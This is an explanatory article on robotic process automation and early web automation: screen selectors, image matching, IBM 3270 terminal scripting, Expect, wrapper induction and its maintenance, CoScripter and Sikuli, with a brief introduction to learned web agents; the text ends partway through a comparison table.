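# Robotic process automation and early learned web agents

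## What a software robot does and how it finds a button

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that does office work by operating the same screens a person would use. Its programs are called software robots, or bots. A bot is an ordinary program that follows a prewritten script to move the mouse pointer, press keys and read text inside other programs' windows. From 2017, researchers also tried a different approach, in which programs learned to fill in web forms by trial and error or by imitating people.

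Definitions of RPA vary, and *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), a review of the research literature, lists several. The fullest comes from the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body, which in 2017 described a "preconfigured software instance that uses business rules and predefined activity choreography" to do work in one or more unrelated systems, "with human exception management". In other words, somebody fixes the steps in advance, and a person handles whatever the steps do not cover. *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020) also requires that an ordinary business user can set up the bot and that one central platform manages it.

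### One invoice number, three ways to move it

A clerk might receive suppliers' invoices by email. For each one, she reads the invoice number, switches to the accounting program, clicks the field for the number, types it in and clicks Save. According to *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025), the trade calls such work a "swivel-chair process", in which a person takes structured data out of one application, applies a rule or two and enters the result in another.

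A programmer could do the clerk's job without the screens by using an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another directly. The new program fetches the email from the mail server and sends the accounting system a message in a fixed format to create invoice number 4471 with its supplier and amount. The accounting system checks the message and returns a confirmation or an error code. Because the new program doesn't open any windows, it keeps working if the software's maker moves the Save button.

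A bot does a clerk's work through the same screens the clerk used. It opens the email, picks out the characters after "Invoice no.", brings the accounting window to the front, finds the right field, types the number and clicks Save. Part of this work is screen scraping, which means reading data from what a program displays for people, and the rest is typing and clicking.

Nobody writes the steps for a learned agent. The agent receives the current screen, either as a picture or as a list of the elements on it, and outputs one action, such as a click at a certain point. It then receives the changed screen and outputs the next action. The first learned agents were trained on one small task or a family of them. A computer-use agent, which came later, is a language-model system that operates screens from an instruction in ordinary language, such as "enter this invoice in the accounts". According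 to earlier research cited in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), an experimental comparison of bots and agents in healthcare, agents cope better with changing pages but may need more computing power and cost more to run, especially on large volumes of work.

### Why firms automate the screen

The API is usually the better choice technically. However, many older programs do not have one, and adding one means modifying a system that the firm may not own or may be afraid to change. *A Pilot Study of a Human-Readable Robotic Process Automation Language* (2023) lists two common obstacles to direct integration: excessive cost and software licences that forbid it. A bot costs much less to introduce and can achieve a similar result. It works on the presentation layer, the windows and forms that a user sees, so the databases and program logic behind them stay unchanged.

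Whether a job suits a bot also depends on its volume. In most offices, a few types of case make up the bulk of the work, and a firm can justify a proper software project for those. Other cases are so unusual that nobody will ever automate them. Bots suit the jobs in between. For example, a university that hires a lecturer has to enter the same person in its payroll, pension, teaching and finance systems, which may not be connected. Repeating this several hundred times a year is tedious enough to be worth automating, but not enough work to justify the cost of connecting the four systems. According to *A Pilot Study of a Human-Readable Robotic Process Automation Language*, the best candidates combine many transactions with a standard form, clear rules and a stable procedure.

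Because designers lay out screens for people, a redesign that a clerk would hardly notice can stop a bot.

### Four ways to find a button

Before a script can click the Save button, it has to determine where the button is on the screen. The simplest method is to store fixed coordinates, such as 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 410 from the top. *Sikuli* (Yeh, Chang and Miller, 2009) describes macro recorders that replay mouse and keyboard events in this way. These recorders work with any application, but the stored positions become wrong if somebody moves the window or resizes it so that its contents rearrange. Measuring from the corner of the window instead of the screen keeps the positions correct when the window moves, but not when its contents rearrange.

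A worse defect of coordinates is that a robot can click the wrong thing without raising an error. *Mouse and keyboard actions*, part of the manual for Microsoft's RPA product Power Automate, lists the errors that a click at given coordinates can raise. The list covers a point outside the screen but not a point with the wrong thing under it, so a click meant for Save that lands on Delete counts as a success.

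Image matching replaces the position with a picture. The script's author cuts a small image of the button out of a screenshot, and at each run the bot compares that image with the screen and clicks the centre of the best match, so the button can move. Since the match is rarely perfect, the author also sets a threshold for how alike the two pictures must be, which in Sikuli runs from 0 to 1. If the threshold is too high, a slight change of shade makes the bot miss the button. If it is too low, the search returns many false matches, as Yeh and colleagues show with a threshold of 0.25. The search was fast enough even on the computers of 2009, typically taking less than a fifth of a second to find a target of 100 by 100 pixels on a screen of 1,600 by 1,200. Matching can fail when a user's choice of colours and fonts changes how the button looks, and it cannot find a button that another window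 covers or that has scrolled out of view. Microsoft says in a support note that image searches can also fail when a bot runs unattended on a machine whose screen resolution differs from the expected one.

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the picture of letters on the screen into characters. The bot then searches for the word "Save" and clicks on it. This still works if the button changes colour or shape, provided the word stays the same and legible. It also helps when a program runs on a distant computer and the bot receives only a picture of its window. OCR makes mistakes, though. In a related tool that looked up help pages from screenshots, Yeh and colleagues reduced the effect of these mistakes by splitting words into overlapping groups of three letters, so "system" misread as "systen" still has three of its four groups right. A word may also appear twice on the screen, so the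 script has to specify which one to click. In Power Automate, both image and text searches raise an error when they find nothing, which makes them safer than coordinates even where they are slower.

Most commercial bots rely on the remaining method, the selector. A selector describes one element on a screen, for example by its type, its name and its place among the other elements, so that the bot can find it. This works because the computer keeps a structured record of the elements in a window as well as drawing them. A browser draws a web page from a tree of elements (buttons, fields, text) called the document object model, or DOM. Desktop programs on Windows expose a similar tree through accessibility interfaces, which screen readers for blind people also use. Microsoft has two of these interfaces. It recommends the newer one wherever possible and keeps the older one for legacy programs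 that offer nothing else.

UiPath's *About Selectors*, part of the manual of one of the main RPA vendors, sets out the notation. For the Save button of an imaginary accounting program, a selector could look like this:

```
<wnd app='ledger.exe' title='Invoice entry'/>
<ctrl role='push button' name='Save'/>
```

Each pair of angle brackets holds one level of the tree, from the outside in. The first line matches a top-level window (`wnd`) that belongs to the program file `ledger.exe` and has "Invoice entry" in its title bar. The second line matches a control (`ctrl`) inside that window with the role of push button and the name "Save". A Save button in another program, such as a word processor, does not match because its window fails the first line. The selector does not include position or colour, so it still matches if the window moves or the button changes colour.

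A reliable selector uses attributes that stay constant. If the title bar reads "Invoice 4471" today and "Invoice 4472" tomorrow, a selector that requires the exact title will fail tomorrow. Microsoft's *Build a custom selector* describes the usual remedies. The person building the bot can require only that the title contain the word "Invoice", replace the number with a variable, or store several selectors for the same element, which the bot tries in order until one succeeds. UiPath's editor generates most selectors automatically when the user points at an element. However, UiPath warns that users may have to write some by hand for applications with changing layouts, which weakens the promise of automation without programmers.

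### Running the bot

An attended bot runs on a person's computer at that person's request. The clerk starts it when an invoice arrives, and she can step in if a decision comes up. An unattended bot runs by itself on a server or another machine set aside for it. According to Microsoft's *Run unattended desktop flows*, Power Automate signs in to the machine, runs the script, signs out and reports what it did, all with the screen locked. The bot therefore needs an account to sign in with. According to Microsoft's *Run desktop flows*, an unattended run also cannot start while a user is signed in to the machine.

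Unattended bots commonly take their cases from a work queue, a list where each bot gets its next item and records the result. Three bots on three machines can share a queue of 300 invoices, and the list shows which are finished, waiting or failed.

An exception is a case or event that the script cannot handle and either retries or passes to a person. If the accounting program froze, the bot can close it and try the same invoice again. If the supplier left the number off the invoice, retrying will not help, and somebody has to write to the supplier.

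A silent failure is a run that reports success but has produced a wrong result. Suppose a supplier changes its email template so that the order number appears where the invoice number used to be. The bot copies the order number, the accounting program accepts it, and the queue marks the item as complete. An exception would have left the case for a person to handle, but a silent failure may go unnoticed until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

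### Agents that learn the task

Describing the learned agents requires three more terms. A web form with two fields, "Invoice no." and "Amount", and a Submit button illustrates all three.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to take actions that earn more reward. The agent has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action on the current screen. At first the probabilities are nearly arbitrary, so the agent clicks and types at random. A checking program awards 1 point if the agent submits the form with both fields correct, and nothing otherwise. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to points more probable. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward. The agent doesn't need demonstrations of how to fill in the form, but someone has to write the checking program.

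Behavioural cloning trains an agent to predict the action a person took in the same situation. People fill in the form many times while a recorder stores each screen with the action they took on it. Training then raises the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action for each screen. The agent needs demonstrations, but no reward or random clicking. Its errors add up over the five actions the form takes (click, type, click, type, submit). An agent that gets each action right 95 per cent of the time completes the whole form only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A wrong click can also lead to a screen that no demonstrator visited, where the agent has nothing to imitate.

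A sparse reward comes only when the agent finishes the whole task. Suppose the task is to fill in two fields, and the agent gets five steps with 20 possible actions at each. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences, and only two succeed, because the fields can be filled in either order. An agent acting at random therefore needs 1.6 million attempts on average to succeed once, which takes about eighteen days at one attempt a second. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the training procedure cannot distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one.

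### Is RPA artificial intelligence?

A classic RPA bot follows a predefined flow, though people often take RPA for a kind of artificial intelligence, partly because of the word "robotic". The flow may contain rules, such as "if the amount exceeds 10,000, send the invoice to a manager", but a person wrote those rules, and the bot handles its thousandth invoice exactly as it handled its first. *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (Gidey, Hillmann and colleagues, 2023), a survey of software that operates interfaces as people do, calls the autonomy of RPA minimal. It also covers a different kind of program, agents that learned to use web pages with only keyboard and mouse operations, on a platform from 2017.

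Vendors have blurred the boundary by adding learned components to scripted bots. These include text recognition and, more recently, what UiPath calls semantic selectors. The bot's author describes an element by its meaning, for instance as the button that submits the form, and an AI model finds it in the DOM. UiPath rates these selectors high for tolerance of screen changes and traditional selectors low, but it is rating its own product and gives no test results. Even with a semantic selector, the script can still determine when to press the button and what to type first.

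Six of the ten cases ahead cover scripted automation. They describe programs that read mainframe terminals, tools that extracted data and replayed actions on web pages, office bots at the telephone company Telefónica O2, the vendors that built an industry, bot maintenance in a hospital and an invoicing department, and bots in government. The other four cover agents. They describe the World of Bits benchmark, training by reward on web forms, the CC-Net agent that learned from human demonstrations, and tests that compare scripted bots with language-model agents on the same tasks.

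## Reading mainframe screens: the IBM 3270 terminal and desktop macro recorders

Programs operated other programs' screens long before the practice was called RPA. An early target was the IBM 3270, a family of display terminals that IBM introduced in 1971 for its mainframes, the large central computers on which big organisations kept their records. The terminal has a screen and a keyboard, but the application runs on the mainframe, or host, which sends the terminal a screenful of text at a time.

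### A screen made of fields

The common model shows 24 rows of 80 characters, or 1,920 positions. A small memory in the terminal, called the buffer, has one storage location for each position. IBM's *3270 Data Stream Programmer's Reference* (1992) explains that the first 80 locations hold the first row, the next 80 hold the second, and so on. A single number therefore identifies any position on the screen. If the count starts from 1 at the top left, the character in row 10, column 5 is at position 9 × 80 + 5 = 725.

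The host divides the screen into fields. Each field begins with a field attribute, a code that occupies one position, looks like a blank and sets the rules for every character up to the next attribute. The operator can type only in unprotected fields. Protection suits labels and results, and trying to type in a protected field locks the keyboard, according to IBM's *3270 field attributes*. Other settings hide what the operator types or stop her from sending anything until she fills in a required field.

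Typing changes only the terminal's buffer. When the operator presses Enter or a function key, the terminal sends the host one block of data containing a code for the key, the cursor position and normally the contents of the fields the operator has changed. A bit in each field attribute, called the modified data tag, records whether the field has changed. After each transmission, the keyboard stays locked until the host releases it, usually when it sends the next screen.

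### A program in the operator's place

In the 1980s, offices began to replace terminals with personal computers running an emulator, a program that duplicates the terminal's functions. The emulator holds the screen buffer in the PC's memory, so another program on the same PC can read it. IBM provided an interface for this purpose, the High Level Language Application Program Interface (HLLAPI), and later an extended version, EHLLAPI. The interface gives programs access only to the terminal's screen and keyboard, not to the accounts or customer records behind them.

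IBM's (1987) guide to the entry-level version describes the result as a "programmed operator" that can work without a person present. The suggested jobs include operating the mainframe's console, monitoring response times and stress testing. A program could also gather data from the host and lay it out on a new screen for the clerk. Programmers could write such programs in BASIC, COBOL, Pascal, C or assembly language, and the interface took up about 12,000 bytes of memory. The host needed nothing beyond what the emulator already required, so the mainframe application did not have to change. IBM was still documenting the interface thirty years later, for PCs running Windows 10.

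### One inquiry, call by call

Suppose a program has to find the amount due on invoice 4471. The accounting application shows a screen headed "INVOICE INQUIRY" with one unprotected field for the invoice number. It responds with a second screen, where the amount follows the label "Amount due:".

According to IBM's *Emulator Programming* (2017), every EHLLAPI call has four parameters: the number of the function, a string of data, the length of that string and a position on the screen. For nearly every function, the fourth parameter comes back holding a return code, where 0 means success. The inquiry could use these calls, with the function numbers on the left:

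```
 1  Connect Presentation Space      A
 4  Wait
 6  Search Presentation Space       INVOICE INQUIRY
 3  Send Key                        @0@F4471@E
 4  Wait
 6  Search Presentation Space       Amount due:
34  Copy Field to String            position 737
 2  Disconnect Presentation Space
```

"Presentation space" is IBM's term for the contents of the emulated screen, including its fields. An emulator can run up to 26 sessions, lettered A to Z, and the first call connects the program to session A. The Wait call pauses the program while the host is busy. The first search then looks for the heading to check that the right screen is showing. If the heading is missing, the search returns code 24, and the program should stop or navigate to the inquiry screen.

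Send Key types the string it receives, in which the @ sign introduces special keys. Here @0 is the Home key, which moves the cursor to the first input field, @F erases the rest of that field, and @E is Enter. New characters overwrite old ones one at a time, so without the erase, typing 4471 over 98765 would leave 44715, which might be someone else's invoice. IBM also warns that the cursor skips ahead automatically when text completely fills certain fields, so a Tab key in the script then moves it one field too far.

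The second search finds the label on the reply screen. If the label starts at position 725, its eleven characters end at 735. Position 736 holds the next field's attribute, and the amount begins at 737. Copy Field to String accepts any position within a field and always copies from the field's beginning. The program receives the characters themselves, so it avoids the misreadings possible with optical character recognition.

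Reading screens this way works better for single cases than for bulk data. IBM calls the copy functions inefficient for many screens of data and refers programmers to the interface's file-transfer functions instead.

A person at the same PC could disrupt the sequence by typing during it. The program can prevent this with Reserve, which locks the operator out of the session, and restore access with Release. IBM notes that, to the host application, the program's keystrokes are "indistinguishable from the ordinary operator input". The host's records will therefore attribute the program's entries to whoever signed on, unless the program has its own account.

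### When the host is ready

Every program that operates a screen has to detect when the screen is ready for the next step. A 3270 session has an explicit signal for this, whereas ordinary desktop programs have no common one. While the host is working, the emulator's status line shows an X followed by a clock symbol or the word SYSTEM. HCL Software's *Wait (4)*, from another manual for the same interface, describes a function that waits up to one minute for this condition to clear. The function returns 4 if the session is busy and 5 if something else, such as a locked keyboard, has blocked input.

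Even so, the signal can come too early. HCL Software's *Notes on Using This Function* warns that a return code of 0 from Wait means only that the host has unlocked the keyboard, and the transaction may still be running. Some hosts unlock it almost at once so that an operator can enter more requests in the meantime. A person looks for the new screen's title before reading from it, and HCL Software's *Scenario 1. A Search Function* recommends the same check for a program, which should search for an expected word, pause, and search again. If the word hasn't appeared after a reasonable time, the program can display a message such as "No Response From Host. Retry?"

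A program that waits for a word to appear can mistake the old screen for the new reply if both contain that word. Suppose the application lets the operator enter the next invoice number directly on the reply screen. After the program sends invoice 4472, the screen for 4471 stays in the buffer until the reply replaces it. A search for "Amount due:" succeeds immediately, and the program copies the amount for 4471 into the record for 4472. Every call returns 0, so the program detects no error. It can avoid this mistake by checking for something that only the new reply contains, such as the number 4472 in the protected field that displays the result.

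The time limit is also a compromise. If the limit is 20 seconds and the host takes 25 at the end of the month, the program reports a failure for a transaction that then completes normally. Repeating an inquiry does no harm, but repeating a payment could pay the supplier twice, so the program has to check whether the first attempt went through before it retries.

### What a fixed grid protects against

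A program working with a 3270 screen avoids several problems that bots face on graphical screens. The amount still begins at position 737 if the user moves the emulator's window, enlarges it or changes its colours. The program reads text as exact characters, so it does not need the similarity threshold that image matching requires. Typing in a protected field, such as a label, locks the keyboard, and the next call can report the problem, whereas a misplaced mouse click may raise no error.

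The grid does not protect a program against changes to the application itself. HCL Software's manual gives the example of a prompt that changes from "Enter Part Number:" to "Enter Component Number:". A person would probably carry on, but a program searching for the old words finds nothing. Changing capitals to small letters can also make the search fail. According to the manual, somebody must reprogram the operator for "even minor changes in the display messages". In practice, one edit by the mainframe team can create work for whoever maintains the program on the PC.

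A moved field can do more damage than a changed prompt. If the label and the amount move together, the program can still find the label and read the amount twelve positions further on. If a redesign puts the amount below its label, the same calculation leads to another field, perhaps the discount, and Copy Field to String copies that instead. The function returns code 6 when the field and the space set aside for it differ in size, so a program that checks for this code will catch some of these errors, but not if the discount field is the same length as the old amount field.

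Unexpected screens are easier to handle, as long as the programmer has planned for them. The host might show a maintenance notice or a prompt for a new password instead of the inquiry screen. The search for "INVOICE INQUIRY" then fails, and the program can pass the case to a person. Without that search, the program would type 4471 and press Enter on whatever screen appeared.

### Expect and the scripted dialogue

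Users of Unix, an operating system common in universities and laboratories, had a related problem. The Unix command line could connect simple programs so that the output of one became the input of the next, but many newer programs worked only if a person answered the questions they printed, one at a time. *Expect* (Libes, 1990) presented a tool that answers such questions from a script. According to *Curing Those Uncontrollable Fits of Interaction*, a later account of that paper's influence, many applications already had macros or other means of automatic control, but these differed from one application to the next.

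An Expect script resembles the dialogue it carries out, and it can contain several paths. The beginning of a script that signs on to a distant computer might look like this:

```
spawn telnet ledger
expect "login:"
send "clerk\r"
expect {
    "Password:"   { send "$password\r" }
    "Try later"   { exit 1 }
    timeout       { exit 2 }
}
```

The `spawn` command starts the program that the script controls, `expect` waits for certain text, and `send` types a reply, with `\r` for the Enter key. After sending the name, the script can handle a password request, a refusal, or no answer.

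A conversation of this kind has no fields and no keyboard lock, so the arrival of the right text is the only evidence that the other program is ready. Expect waits ten seconds for that text unless the script sets another limit. If the text doesn't arrive in time and the script has no `timeout` branch, the script continues with the next line. The first `expect` in the example has no such branch, so if the remote computer takes twelve seconds to print "login:", the script sends the name "clerk" before the prompt appears. The script's author can prevent this by adding a `timeout` branch.

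### Recording the mouse and keyboard

Terminal users also had macros, which replayed a series of keystrokes when the user pressed one key. In one of IBM's examples, pressing Alt+Y moves the cursor to column 35 of the second line and writes a company's name and city there. The macro depends on the grid, which keeps column 35 of the second line in the same place.

Desktop recorders applied the idea to screens without a grid. Windows 3.0, released in 1990, came with an accessory called Recorder, which stored the user's key presses and mouse actions and played them back. Such a recording includes the pointer's position at each click and the time between events, but not what was under the pointer or why the user paused. The clicks therefore had the usual weaknesses of stored coordinates, although Recorder could measure positions from the corner of a window instead of the corner of the screen.

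The recorded pauses cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the user opened the accounting program, waited two seconds for it to appear, typed 4471 and pressed Enter. If the program takes five seconds to appear during replay, the keystrokes arrive three seconds early and go to whichever window is active, which may be a half-written email. Replaying the macro at full speed makes the problem worse because it removes the two-second pause.

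Longer pauses make the failure rarer but slow the macro down. If a macro handles 300 invoices and waits six times for each, adding three seconds to each wait makes every run an hour and a half longer, even on days when the accounting program is fast. The macro still fails if a screen takes ten seconds to appear.

Two free scripting tools for Windows, AutoIt (1999) and AutoHotkey (2003), offered a better method. Both can wait until a window with a given title becomes active, with an optional time limit, so a script can adapt to how quickly the application responds. Both can also send a click to a named control inside the window instead of a point on the screen. However, a window can become active before its contents have loaded, just as a host can unlock the keyboard before it has finished the transaction, so a reliable script also checks for particular text or a particular button. Both tools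 still accept plain coordinates and fixed pauses, and scripts that rely on them have the same weaknesses as a recording.

Even a perfectly timed recording repeats exactly what the user did, so a macro recorded while entering invoice 4471 enters invoice 4471 every time it runs. To enter a different invoice, somebody has to replace the number in the recording with a variable, so the user has to do some programming. *Watch What I Do*, a 1993 book on programming by demonstration, describes a Macintosh program called Eager that was designed to avoid this step. Eager monitored the user's actions for a repetitive task and indicated what it predicted she would do next. The user never had to mark the start of an example or answer a question. Eager treated an action that matched its prediction as confirmation and any other action as a rejection.

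## Extracting data and replaying actions on web pages, 1997 to 2010

In the 1990s, websites began to publish telephone directories, product catalogues and share prices as pages for people to read. A programmer who needed the same data for a price-comparison service, for example, usually had no API to call. Standards for exchanging data existed, but Kushmerick, Weld and Doorenbos (1997) pointed out in *Wrapper Induction for Information Extraction* that they depended on the cooperation of the sites, which was rare. Programmers therefore wrote wrappers, which are programs that each extract data fields from the pages of one website, much as the terminal programs copied fields from mainframe screens. However, a web page has no fixed grid, and its owner can redesign it at any time. Researchers soon began to measure how often wrappers broke, and some tried to automate the repairs.

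### Learning the strings around a field

A browser receives a page as HTML, a text in which tags in angle brackets mark the layout. The tag `<B>` starts bold type and `</B>` ends it, `<I>` and `</I>` do the same for italics, `<P>` starts a paragraph, `<BR>` breaks the line and `<HR>` draws a rule across the page. A supplier's list of unpaid invoices might look like this:

```
<B>Open invoices</B><P>
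<B>4471</B> <I>310.00</I><BR>
<B>4472</B> <I>95.50</I><BR>
<HR><B>Total</B> <I>405.50</I>
```

The simplest wrapper stores the strings to the left and right of each field, here `<B>` and `</B>` for the invoice number and `<I>` and `</I>` for the amount. It searches for them in turn from the top of the page. The heading on this page is also bold, so the wrapper mistakes "Open invoices" for an invoice number and pairs it with 310.00, skipping invoice 4471. It then reads invoice 4472 correctly but mistakes "Total" for another invoice number.

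Kushmerick and colleagues had the same difficulty with a list of telephone country codes, and they added two more strings, one to mark the end of the page's head and one to mark the start of its tail. Here those strings are `<P>` and `<HR>`. The wrapper first skips past `<P>`, then keeps reading one number and one amount at a time as long as the next `<B>` comes before the next `<HR>`. It now returns only 310.00 for invoice 4471 and 95.50 for invoice 4472.

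Wrapper induction finds these six strings from examples. A person marks the invoice numbers and amounts on a few pages. The program compares the text after each invoice number and keeps a string that all of it starts with, such as `</B>`. It also compares the text before each amount and keeps a string that all of it ends with, such as `<I>`. The string before the invoice number is harder to find because `<B>` also occurs in the heading and the total line. The program tries candidates for this string with different head and tail strings until one combination reproduces the marked data on every example page. The strings can be ordinary words as well as tags.

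The paper gives a mathematical bound on the number of example pages needed to guarantee a good wrapper. For a site with four fields and about five rows per page, at least 72 pages are needed for 90 per cent confidence that the wrapper will fail on no more than one page in ten. In practice the program needed far fewer, averaging about 5 pages for an email directory and 29 for a telephone directory, even though these averages include trials in which automatic labellers made many mistakes.

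Wrappers of this type could handle only 48 of 100 sites that Kushmerick and colleagues picked at random from an index. In a doctoral thesis also called *Wrapper Induction for Information Extraction*, Kushmerick (1997) raised the share to 70 per cent by adding other types of wrapper.

### The same invoices with the columns swapped

Suppose the supplier now puts the amount before the invoice number:

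```
<B>Open invoices</B><P>
<I>310.00</I> <B>4471</B><BR>
<I>95.50</I> <B>4472</B><BR>
<HR><B>Total</B> <I>405.50</I>
```

A clerk sees the same two invoices, but the wrapper now returns the wrong amounts. It skips past `<P>`, finds the first `<B>` and reads 4471. The next `<I>` is now on the line below, so it returns 95.50 as the amount for invoice 4471. For invoice 4472, it continues past the horizontal rule and returns the total, 405.50. The wrapper reports no error because the result has the right number of rows, real invoice numbers and correctly formatted amounts. If a payment program uses these figures, the firm underpays invoice 4471 and overpays invoice 4472.

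Some redesigns cause a more visible failure. If the supplier replaces every `<B>` with `<STRONG>`, which browsers also display in bold, the wrapper finds no invoices and returns an empty list. Somebody will probably notice, although an empty list could also mean the firm has nothing to pay.

### Detecting a broken wrapper

Programmers often check software with regression tests, which run a program on a known input and compare the output with a stored correct answer. This would reveal the swapped columns, because the amount of invoice 4471 should not change from week to week. But a share price can change, so a different answer may only mean that the market has moved. *Regression Testing for Wrapper Maintenance* (Kushmerick, 1999) therefore proposed RAPTURE, a program that tests whether new output resembles earlier correct output. RAPTURE compares general features such as the number of words,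 their average length and the proportions of letters, digits and HTML tags. If the new values are too improbable, it reports that the wrapper has failed. In experiments with 27 sites, RAPTURE did substantially better than ordinary regression testing.

The proportion of HTML tags was enough to detect nearly all the changes at those sites. A wrapper that misses a field's right-hand string keeps copying text, including tags, until it finds the string somewhere else. The swapped columns produce no stray tags, so this check would not detect them.

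*Wrapper Maintenance* (Lerman, Minton and Knoblock, 2003) added a description of what correct data looks like. Its program, DataProG, learns from correct values of a field how they usually begin. It sorts each word, number or punctuation mark into types, such as "number" or "capitalised word", and then looks for sequences that occur more often than expected by chance. In one example, five street addresses such as "512 Oak Street" all start with a number and two capitalised words. The researchers put the probability of a capitalised word at 0.18, so the chance of finding one in third place all five times is 0.18⁵, or about 0.0002. DataProG therefore includes a capitalised word in third place in the pattern.

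The program learns only from correct values, so it keeps details that might seem unnecessary. If it checked only for a number at the start, it could tell a street address from a city name, but it would also accept a postcode as a street address.

To test a wrapper, the monitoring program repeats the same queries and counts how many of the new values match each pattern. It also measures general features, such as the number of rows per page. It then combines the differences into one figure:

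q = Σ (tᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

Here tᵢ is the new value of feature i, and eᵢ is the value expected from the old data. The program reports a failure if q is above a threshold, which depends on the number of features and how strict the test is.

Suppose 20 of 30 shares fell and 10 rose on the day the program collected its examples, and 6 fell and 24 rose on the day of the test. Calculated from only the counts of minus and plus signs, q is (6 − 20)²/20 + (24 − 10)²/10 = 9.8 + 19.6 = 29.4. The threshold for two features at the researchers' setting is about 10.8, so the program reports a broken wrapper when the market has merely recovered. Lerman and colleagues had a false alarm for this reason at a site with share prices.

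They monitored 27 wrappers from May 1999 to March 2000, collecting new results every seven to ten days. In 438 comparisons, they found 37 changes by hand. Seven came from changes to the wrappers themselves, such as adding a dollar sign to a price. The other 30 came from the sites, slightly more than one per wrapper in ten months. At that rate, a firm with a hundred wrappers could expect two or three breaks a week, though the sample was small and the web was still young.

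The program detected 35 of the 37 changes and raised 13 false alarms. This total of 15 errors matches the paper's detailed results, although its abstract gives 16. About one alarm in four was false, mostly because web addresses contained changing codes or patterns were too specific. The paper also reports an accuracy of 97 per cent, but most comparisons involved no change, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right in 92 per cent of them. The detection of all but two of the changes is better evidence that the method worked. On the same data, a check of HTML tags alone missed 17 changes, although Lerman and colleagues used a different statistical test from RAPTURE's.

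Learned patterns would detect a redesign that put a due date in place of the amount, but not the swapped columns, because 95.50 and 310.00 both look like amounts.

### Repairing the wrapper automatically

After an alarm, somebody usually had to mark up new example pages. The 2012 survey *Web Data Extraction, Applications and Techniques* describes manual maintenance as suitable for small problems but not for large collections of pages. Lerman and colleagues tried to automate the marking by using information the program already had about the data.

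If a directory site redesigns its page for a restaurant, the program searches the new page for text that starts and ends like the addresses it extracted before. There may be hundreds of candidates, so it discards those that have an unusual length or belong to the page's fixed text. It groups the rest by their position and the words around them. It then chooses the group that shares the most values with the old data, because a restaurant usually keeps its address when a website changes its layout. If no values match, it chooses the group that best fits the learned patterns. The program gives the chosen group to the original learning program as examples, and the learning program produces a new wrapper.

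In tests on ten sites, 90 per cent of the values the new wrappers extracted were correct, and the wrappers found 80 per cent of the values they should have. However, these figures come mostly from pages whose layout had not changed. The sites had too few real redesigns for a proper test, so the researchers repeated the repair for pages from different dates, whether or not the layout was different.

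The results for seven real changes at five sites were less consistent. The repaired wrappers worked well for most fields at Amazon, but at a business directory called Smartpages they recovered no street addresses, city names or telephone numbers. The researchers expected more examples to help there. The program also confused fields of the same type. At one site, it sometimes took a share's opening or highest price for the current price, and at another it confused the day's high or low temperature with the current one. Automatic repairs of this kind can do harm when a wrapper that was known to be broken starts returning wrong data that nobody notices.

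The method could not repair the supplier's page because it worked only for pages that described a single item. Lists needed more correctly marked examples than the program could guarantee.

### CoScripter and readable steps

A wrapper reads pages, but office work also involves clicking and typing. Programming by demonstration lets a person create a script for such work by doing the task once while a recorder watches. IBM researchers used this approach in CoScripter, an add-on for the Firefox browser that they first called Koala. Earlier Firefox add-ons could also change or automate pages, but, as Mozilla (2007) explained, one of the best known, Greasemonkey, required detailed knowledge of the programming language JavaScript. CoScripter wrote its recordings as steps in something close to English. A script for the supplier's site could look like this:

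```
enter your "account number" into the "Account:" textbox
you enter your password
click the "Sign in" button
click the "Open invoices" link
```

In the first step, CoScripter fills in the account number from a list of the user's personal details, so a colleague can run the same script with her own number. The word "you" in the second step makes CoScripter pause until she types her password. Users shared their scripts on a wiki.

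A reader can also check such a script without knowing how to program. Udell (2007), in *the social scripting continuum*, tried one that updated a person's Facebook status and found that a step named "Password" instead of the "Login" button.

CoScripter compared each step with the page and made its best guess at what the author meant, so people could edit a script or write a step by hand without using exact wording. But Leshed, Haber and colleagues (2008), in *CoScripter*, describe a user whose script had the step "click the Health link". On a page without such a link, CoScripter clicked some other link and ended up on an unpredictable page, whereas a strict program would have stopped. Instructions that people had written for each other were harder still to interpret. Lau, Drews and Nichols (2008), in *Interpreting Hand-Written How-To Documentation*, compared three interpreters on instructions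 for 43 web tasks, and the best correctly interpreted 53 per cent of them.

Leshed and colleagues first interviewed 18 employees of a large corporation about their work. Many did the same tasks on the company's websites, such as claiming expenses, and 13 had learned procedures by trial and error. The researchers then studied how employees used CoScripter over more than ten months. Of the 601 people who tried it, 54 were active users, meaning they had run scripts at least five times, had used it for a week or more and had used it in the past two months. Another 43 had been regular users but had stopped.

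The researchers emailed everyone who had stopped using CoScripter or had never become a regular user. Thirty replied, and ten of them described reliability problems, including trouble with pop-up windows and buttons made of images. Seven said they had too few suitable tasks. Five wanted features such as repetition and branching, which would have made CoScripter more like a programming language. Those who replied may not be typical, but committed users also reported reliability problems. The researchers interviewed eight people, most of them chosen for heavy use, and four said CoScripter had misinterpreted steps.

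Some users still found it very useful. One had the Windows scheduler run his script six times each weekday, which made it an unattended bot in practice. A communications manager spent two or three hours making two scripts work for other people, then offered them to 7,000 employees. Sharing also created a new way to break a script. One user edited a colleague's script without realising there was only one copy, and then had to restore it.

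### Sikuli and the look of a button

CoScripter relied on text labels, which image buttons may lack. Sikuli, the image-matching tool from Yeh and colleagues, could find a button using only a picture of it in the script. The rest of the script was ordinary Python, so it could include the repetition and branching that CoScripter's users had wanted. Sikuli could also operate desktop programs.

Sikuli could allow for some changes in appearance by comparing the picture at several sizes, in case the screen resolution had changed, or in shades of grey, in case the user had chosen different colours. This comparison could be too slow for large targets such as whole windows, so Sikuli looked for small, distinctive patches of them, such as corners. Each patch it recognised gave an estimate of the target's centre, and a cluster of estimates indicated a match.

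The user study in the Sikuli paper tested only the related tool for looking up help pages. Twelve people averaged 4.0 seconds per query with screenshots and 8.6 seconds with keywords, and they found the results about equally relevant. The study is evidence that people can easily use screenshots to indicate what they mean, but it did not measure how long a Sikuli script keeps working.

The studies did not test the three approaches side by side, so this comparison is based on how each one finds its target.

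| Change to the page | Learned wrapper | CoScripter | Sikuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| The element moves | Works if the strings around the field and the order of fields stay the same | Works if the label stays the same | Works if the element is visible |
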